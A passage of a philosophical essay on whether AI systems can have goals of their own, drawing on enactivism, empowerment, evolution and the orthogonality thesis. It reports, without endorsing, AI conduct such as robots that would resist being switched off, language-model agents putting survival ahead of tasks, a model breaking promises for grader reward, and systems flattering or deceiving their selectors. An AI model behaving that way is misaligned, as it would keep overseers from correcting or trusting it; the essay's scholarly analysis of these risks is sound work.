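Jaeger could answer that no designer gave the bacterium its genes for a purpose, but whether a goal is a system's own can't depend on where the goal came from. Suppose engineers assembled a bacterium from chemicals to clean a polluted pond, and made it feed on the pollutant. They would have chosen its food for their own reasons, but it would still grow when it fed and die when it didn't. On the enactive account, it would have as much of a goal as any other bacterium. Dennett made a similar point with his robot that protects a sleeper for centuries.

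It might matter more who can change the standard of success. DQN's designers could reverse the sign of its reward, and every move that had counted as a success would become a failure. Nobody can make starvation good for a bacterium by deciding that it is. But this difference is largest during training. After training, DQN will keep playing as before even if its designers change their minds, unless they retrain it. To that extent, DQN's goal is more its own than the drinks machine's, which changed when its owners put the machine to a new use.

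The clearest remaining difference is what happens when each fails. A bacterium dies if it can't find food, but DQN keeps running whatever its score. When it loses a game, it starts another, and at most, training adjusts some of its weights.

A trained agent can therefore have a goal, in a sense that explains what it does, even if nothing is good or bad for it. Jaeger makes a strong case that current programs do not have anything at stake the way organisms do. But he goes too far in concluding that they have no goals of their own.

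### Staying able to act

Some researchers have tried to give machines something like an organism's interest in its own condition. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose that a machine should maximise its "empowerment", which measures how much its actions could affect what it senses next. In state *s* it is

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*S*′; *A*),

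where *A* is the action, *S*′ is the next sensor reading and *I* is the mutual information between them, meaning how many bits the reading reveals about the action. The maximum is over all the ways of dividing probability among the actions.

When every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the machine can tell apart. Suppose a robot can stay still or move one step in any of four directions, and can see where it ends up. In the middle of a room it has five possible results, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, which leaves three results and about 1.6 bits. If someone switches the robot off, it can no longer affect anything, so its empowerment is zero.

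Guckelsberger and Salge treat zero empowerment as a kind of death, because a robot in that state can't restore itself. In an earlier simulation, agents that maximised empowerment survived severe energy shortages without being told to avoid death. The measure refers to no particular task and depends only on the robot's own actions and sensors, so they consider it intrinsic enough to meet the enactive requirements. They also point out that a robot that maximised empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off.

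But people would still have chosen to make the robot maximise this quantity. Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that this doesn't make the robot's existence precarious, and most robots can spend a week switched off without harm.

Empowerment also has the weakness that the delusion box exposed. It counts differences in what the robot senses, even if they don't correspond to differences in the room. If the robot found a switch that could make its camera show any of 1,000 stored pictures, its empowerment near the switch would rise to about 10 bits, but it would have gained no influence over the room. A robot that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to leave the switch, though one that planned further ahead might go to recharge its battery.

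### A network that takes its own medicine

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested more directly whether vulnerability helps a machine to learn. Their neural network classified pictures of handwritten digits, and the digits could change its learning rate, which sets how much it changes in response to each error. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate, and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. The researchers compare this to having to tell coffee from beer while also drinking one or the other to stay alert.

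After every 100 pictures, the network could accept or reject a change to its learning rate determined by the digit it had just seen. It simulated itself on recent pictures with both the changed rate and the existing one, and accepted the change if the new rate made it more accurate. Meanwhile, the researchers kept swapping labels, so that pictures of 0 might suddenly count as 9 and pictures of 9 as 0.

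When the labels stayed the same, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. With 500 label swaps in each pass through the data, about one every 100 pictures, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. A third network, whose learning rate changed at random, performed erratically.

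Man and colleagues conclude that adding vulnerability can help a learner adapt. However, their published pseudocode changes the learning rate according to the digit the network predicts, not the digit in the picture. A network that classified a 9 as a 0 would get the effect of a 0. Misclassifying a digit therefore doesn't expose the network to an effect that conflicts with its prediction, and its test on recent pictures screens out changes that don't seem to help.

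The improvement may come entirely from that test, which lets the network learn faster when the labels keep changing. To find out, the researchers would need to compare their network with one that used the same test to set its learning rate but that the digits couldn't affect. They didn't do this or compare their network with standard methods of adjusting the learning rate. The experiment shows that a network can benefit from regulating how it learns, but provides little evidence that it benefits from being vulnerable.

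### Six agents on a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had long-term memory and a monthly budget. Every call to the language model cost money, and an agent that used up its budget counted as dead. The agents had no assigned task. They became more active without prompting, changed strategy when their mass posts attracted little interest, and earned a first outside income.

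The agents also had a good deal of help from people, who created their accounts and repaired failures. One agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. The researchers had also removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation. They describe the project as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment, and don't claim to have created artificial life.

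An agent's efforts to survive don't show that anything can be bad for it. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that language models in a simulated world of scarcity sometimes put survival ahead of their assigned tasks, although nobody had programmed them to preserve themselves. The paper suggests that they learned this from human writing. A model could imitate people who fear death even if nothing can be bad for it.

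### Whether danger improves accuracy

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue in *Position* that language models can't properly care about the truth, and that machines that prioritized their own continued existence would learn the value of truth. False beliefs can be dangerous, so a system with something at stake has a reason to be accurate, but having that reason doesn't give it the information it needs to become accurate.

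Suppose two robots have to learn how strong a wind it takes to blow them off a narrow bridge. One would shatter if it fell, while the other would land in a net and receive a reward of −1. The robot with the net can learn from each of a hundred falls, but the fragile one can't learn even from its first. Selection among many fragile robots could eventually produce some that judged the wind well, but the robot with the net would probably learn to do so sooner.

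Danger might still make a system look for evidence that it would otherwise ignore, which is part of Paolo and colleagues' point. But Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent also looks for evidence, and it values knowledge without needing it to survive.

Having something at stake better explains why an error matters to the system that makes it. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards D-fucose, a chemical that resembles the sugar galactose but can't feed the bacterium. A bacterium with nothing else to eat would starve in it. That is bad for the bacterium even if nobody observes it, whereas a thermostat's false reading is bad only for the people in the room.

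But the bacterium's need for food doesn't settle what its receptors represent, which is as unclear as it was for the frog. The need also doesn't help the receptors tell the two chemicals apart. The bacterium has no way to correct this mistake even though it can die of it, whereas Lean's kernel almost never accepts an invalid proof and wouldn't be harmed if it did.

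## Humans and contraception: do selected goals stay tied to what selected them?

A bacterium that stopped swimming towards sugar would soon starve, so its behaviour stays close to what selection favoured in its ancestors. Human desires are less tightly constrained. Natural selection shaped them through their effects on reproduction, yet people who understand this still use contraception.

In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky treats this as a warning about AI. An individual's inclusive genetic fitness measures how many copies of its genes it passes on, directly or by helping relatives. Yudkowsky argues that selection for fitness produced people who don't pursue it. Similarly, training an AI system on an exact measure of success needn't make that measure the system's goal, especially in situations unlike its training.

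Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain how this could happen in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes would need to understand winter, hunger and mating. Its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any squirrel had a brain capable of that, so selection favoured a simple urge to hide nuts. Similarly, sweet foods used to be nourishing, and a liking for sweetness was easier to evolve than a concept of nutrition. People still liked sweetness after they learned to make sweets that are bad for them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training produces similar substitutes in AI, such as an urge to flatter users in place of a wish to help them.

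False beliefs are easier to correct than goals. Yudkowsky writes that "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", but not at a goal that matches the training signal only in the cases training included. Someone who thinks a deep river is shallow will find out by stepping into it. But no fact contradicts a preference for having two children rather than ten, although selection may make that preference rarer in later generations.

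### Children without DNA

In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that most people want children by arguing that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, although a man trying to spread his genes would gladly pay to donate. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery, leaving her personality unchanged and protecting her from every disease. They expect most parents would eventually want it for their children, even though it would end the family's genetic line.

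*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* uses a harsher test, asking whether you would agree to be killed now if something made from your atoms would then spread your genes as effectively as possible. A creature whose only goal was fitness would accept. These examples make it hard to believe that people want fitness for its own sake, but they don't show that people have lost the desires that selection gave them, such as the desire to raise healthy children.

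### Breeding pale moths

The essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* uses that point to reply that fitness was never the target of selection. It gives the example of a breeder who likes pale moths. He has 100 moths, and a single gene with a light and a dark version affects their colour. He breeds every moth that looks pale to him, and each of those passes on 100 copies of the gene.

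| Versions carried | Moths | Moths that breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |

The 120 light copies in the first generation become 5,400, a fitness of 45. The 80 dark copies become 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The light version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. The breeder wanted pale moths, so it would be odd to say he was trying to produce fit ones. The fitness figures measure how strongly he favoured the pale moths. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this reading, arguing that on each of four definitions, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

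What natural selection favours changes over time. Soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, and when the air became cleaner, pale moths had the advantage again. The essay argues that selection gave people many separate desires, including desires for sex and for children, and that people still act on them. People have long limited the size of their families. Some foraging peoples practised infanticide, and foragers had smaller families than farmers, for whom children were more useful. The essay concludes that an AI system trained towards one unchanging standard might keep to it even more reliably than people have kept to their mixture of desires.

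The point about fitness seems right, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need selection to have a target. Selection strengthened the liking for sweetness because sweet food was nourishing, and the liking outlasted that connection. Even the breeder doesn't get exactly what he wants. Eight of the 80 moths he breeds carry no light version of the gene, because he can select only for how moths look to him. If he inspected them under a yellow lamp, he would end up with moths that look pale in that light. The human example is therefore a good reason to expect a system to keep whatever its training strengthened, which may not be what its trainers intended. A possible case is the version of o3 that broke promises when it believed its grader would reward this.

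### Eight billion people can't be a failure

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* accepts that evolution had something like a goal, but argues that humans met it. If the goal was to make many copies of human genes, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. The essay adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out that way.

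One reader objected that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether or not the population grows. Suppose carriers of a gene always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene harms everyone as it spreads. When it is rare, non-carriers leave one surviving offspring each and carriers leave 1.1. When everybody has it, each individual leaves only 0.88. The gene's share increases until everybody has it, and the population then shrinks by 12% a generation. On this view, people who could have large families and choose not to are failing by evolution's standard, however many people there are.

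The essay's author answered that selection also acts between groups and species, so genes that ruin their carriers' population can eventually be selected against. Whichever measure is better, the size of the human population shows that creatures can do very well by a standard they don't aim at. For most of human history, people who wanted food and sex and cared for their children left descendants whether or not they cared about their genes. A designer might be satisfied with an AI system that worked the same way.

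Desires that were selected because they led people to have children sustain a population only while they keep having that effect. Most people alive today exist because those desires did lead to children in earlier generations, so the size of the population is weak evidence about what happens once technology lets people satisfy the desires without having children. Births per woman have fallen in every region of the world since 1950, and in the most industrialised regions they have dropped from roughly three or four to two or fewer.

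Selection could correct this over many generations, because people who want more children would leave more descendants, but only if the preference is heritable and culture doesn't change faster. Even then, selection would work by replacing people rather than changing their minds. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be discarding a system after it had done what it wasn't supposed to do.

### Could a genius want only paperclips?

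Even if selection doesn't give agents its own standard as a goal, it may still rule out some goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The usual example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

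In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a qualified version of the orthogonality thesis. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wanted to be less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals so complicated that the agent would need, say, 20 years to check what its goal was. He claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with any of the remaining goals.

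He argues that anyone who denied this would have to believe that there is some goal no efficient system could pursue. They would also have to believe that a human society with a million years, enormous resources and a strong motive would fail to design such a system, and would even fail to pursue the goal effectively itself. That is very hard to believe of a goal like making paperclips. A society might want paperclips only as a means to something else, such as avoiding a threat, but its intelligence wouldn't stop it from making them.

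Armstrong's claim is about which agents are possible. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that claim but argues that agents that value intelligence itself, and keep their options open, would tend to outcompete agents with narrow goals and so last longer. A paperclip maximiser would have to preserve its idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, keep caring about paperclips after learning that this was an accident of its training, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. All of this takes resources that a competitor could use to become more capable.

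How much this matters depends on the size of the handicap and the length of the competition. Suppose, with invented figures, that one system increases its resources by 10% in each round, and a paperclip maximiser manages 9.9% because it has to look after its goal. After 100 rounds, the first system has only about 10% more resources than the second. After 1,000 rounds, it has about two and a half times as much, which could be decisive.

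A paperclip maximiser could also avoid most of the handicap by putting off making paperclips and spending its early years on science and computing power, as a system that valued intelligence for its own sake would. The essay replies that behaving sensibly for a time doesn't show that the machine's motives would survive long reflection. As evidence that they might not, it points out that human drives have broadened. An ancestral urge to look into the next valley, for example, may have helped to produce telescopes and particle accelerators. But the essay admits that people still crave sugar, and even if human goals have broadened, that shows at most that goals can drift, not that selection drives them towards intelligence.

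The essay's author thinks the dispute depends mainly on whether lock-in is possible. A system with a foolish goal might win once, early on, and then prevent any rival from appearing. The author answers that keeping so much power would require constant thought. That is plausible, but needing to stay intelligent wouldn't give the winner a reason to give up paperclips. A reader also objected that ants have been enormously successful without being clever. Large numbers of simple, fast-copying agents might do better than a few brilliant ones.

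The argument gives some reason to expect certain goals to become rarer under long, open competition. It doesn't imply that the surviving goals would be good for people, as its author says. It also has little force for a system that doesn't have to compete. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips could last indefinitely if its owners wanted paperclips and paid for its electricity.

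### Wolves and spaniels

AI companies do compete with one another, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that this competition amounts to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out his case before criticising it. Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin proposed for natural selection:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Some kinds survive and reproduce more than others.
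3. Offspring tend to inherit the differences that matter.

AI systems seem to meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies build many different systems, some are more successful than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. In nature, selection usually favours creatures that look after themselves and compete for resources. Hendrycks therefore expects the most successful AI systems to become selfish and seek power. For example, a system that breaks the law when nobody will notice may earn a company more than one that never does.

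The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders have made many breeds gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive dogs from reproducing. Domesticated animals differ from wild ones because people decide which of them breed. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated so far, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. They write that GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Developers also plan many of their changes and borrow ideas from rival companies, whereas natural selection works mostly on small, unplanned variations.

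This is a good answer to the claim that selection must produce selfishness. It also explains how an arbitrary goal could survive, since a breeder can preserve traits that would be a handicap in the wild. But whether domestication produces something safe depends on the breeder's aims. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that people have bred some dogs to fight, and that an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. In their terms, such systems would be domesticated but not safe.

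Domestication also depends on what the breeder can see. A system that understood how people were selecting it might hide the traits they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. They add that natural selection would be responsible only if the deception built up over many generations without anyone selecting against it.

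The reply is a fair defence of their claim about natural selection, but it is less reassuring about AI. A system can learn that some answers please its judges, including false ones they mistake for honest reports, without caring about its own survival. Yudkowsky points out that human raters make systematic errors, so a system that learns to predict their ratings accurately will learn those errors too.

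Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that it could be gravely dangerous if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. They call this "going feral". Even then, selection might not be blind, because intelligent systems could plan their own successors. The successors' goals would then depend on the planners' goals.

### Street's dilemma

Whether a goal would survive is separate from whether it is worth having. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that people have a duty to maximise their fitness just because selection shaped them, and few people would disagree. But if fitness isn't the right standard, it is puzzling why the values selection gave us should be right either.

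In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) turns this puzzle into an argument against realism about value. Realists believe that at least some facts about what is good or bad, or what people have reason to do, don't depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes. Street starts from the premise that selection has had an enormous, though indirect, influence on those attitudes. Almost everyone thinks that they have special duties to their own children and that a favour deserves a favour in return. Our ancestors inherited simpler tendencies to feel this way, which helped them reproduce. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that killing another male's young was sometimes called for, and our considered moral judgements would probably be different too.

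Realists then have to explain how this influence relates to the independent truths about value. If they say there is no relation, Street says, then forming values under the influence of selection is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Some of our values might match the truths by luck, but most would probably be wrong.

Street argues that we can test a value only against our other values and the non-evaluative facts. If selection distorted all our values, any value we used to judge another would be distorted too, so thinking critically about our values may not be enough to steer them.

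Realists can instead claim that selection favoured ancestors who recognised truths about value. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is poor science. Her alternative is the adaptive link account, in which a value works somewhat like a reflex. Judging that we should return favours leads us to help those who help us, which promotes reproduction whether or not the judgement is true. Her account is simpler because it needs no independent truths about value.

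Comparing values with perception makes her point clearer. We have to mention the cliff to explain why it helped our ancestors to believe there was one ahead, but we can explain why it helped them to love their children by mentioning only what loving parents do. The foraging simulations showed that selection can favour accurate percepts when an animal has enough different uses for them, but nothing comparable seems to push values towards independent truths.

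### If pleasure is good

Some realists still defend tracking. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to it fail. The better-known reply is that values and truths could match without either causing the other. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, calls this a pre-established harmony. His version assumes that survival is good. Selection gave us values that helped our ancestors survive, so those values would tend to point towards something good even though our ancestors did not detect its goodness.

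Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* starts instead from the claim that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it. Selection made our ancestors enjoy things that helped them reproduce, such as nourishing food and the welfare of their children, and people came to value what they enjoyed. If pleasure is usually good, selection made these things good by making them pleasant, so it is no coincidence that we are correct in believing they are good.

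This reply depends on the belief that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, which selection may have given us. Skarsaune answers that he needn't prove it, because if it is false, then many or most of our evaluative beliefs are false anyway, and realists should accept that. He has shown that realism is consistent with evolution, but he hasn't given someone who doubts that pleasure is good any reason to stop doubting. We can't justify trusting our senses without using them either, but we can at least explain how they came to respond to real cliffs.

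Street concludes that truths about value depend on our attitudes. On one such view, a person has a reason to do something if she would judge that she does after making all her evaluative judgements consistent. A person can still be wrong about a particular case, but the view explains how values shaped by selection could be mostly right, because there is no independent standard they have to match.

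### Do designers choose better than selection?

Unlike natural selection, a designer can give a machine a goal because she thinks it is good. But her judgement comes from the same evolved values. If selection left those values mostly wrong, copying them into a machine won't correct them. Training can add further errors, since it also links situations to responses that earn approval, whether or not they deserve it.

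Skarsaune's reply is weaker for machines than for people because it relies on selection having made people enjoy the things they came to value. Rewarding a machine for making paperclips leads it to make paperclips, but does not make paperclips good unless the machine can feel pleasure. The machine's goal could still be good if it served people or animals who can feel pleasure and pain. The goal would then be correct because of them and the designers who chose it, not because of the training method.

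Designer-set goals fare better if Street is right that value depends on attitudes. Designers can compare what a machine pursues with what they would want after careful thought, and retrain it when the two differ. Human desires evolved without any such check. The check works only if designers notice the difference, and it leaves open whose considered values should count.

A more intelligent machine might discover truths about value that people have missed, if there are any. The orthogonality thesis implies that it might know them and still not care. Armstrong remarks that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to refuse to detonate because people will die. A much cleverer missile might understand why killing them was wrong, but its designers would still have to make that knowledge affect what it did.
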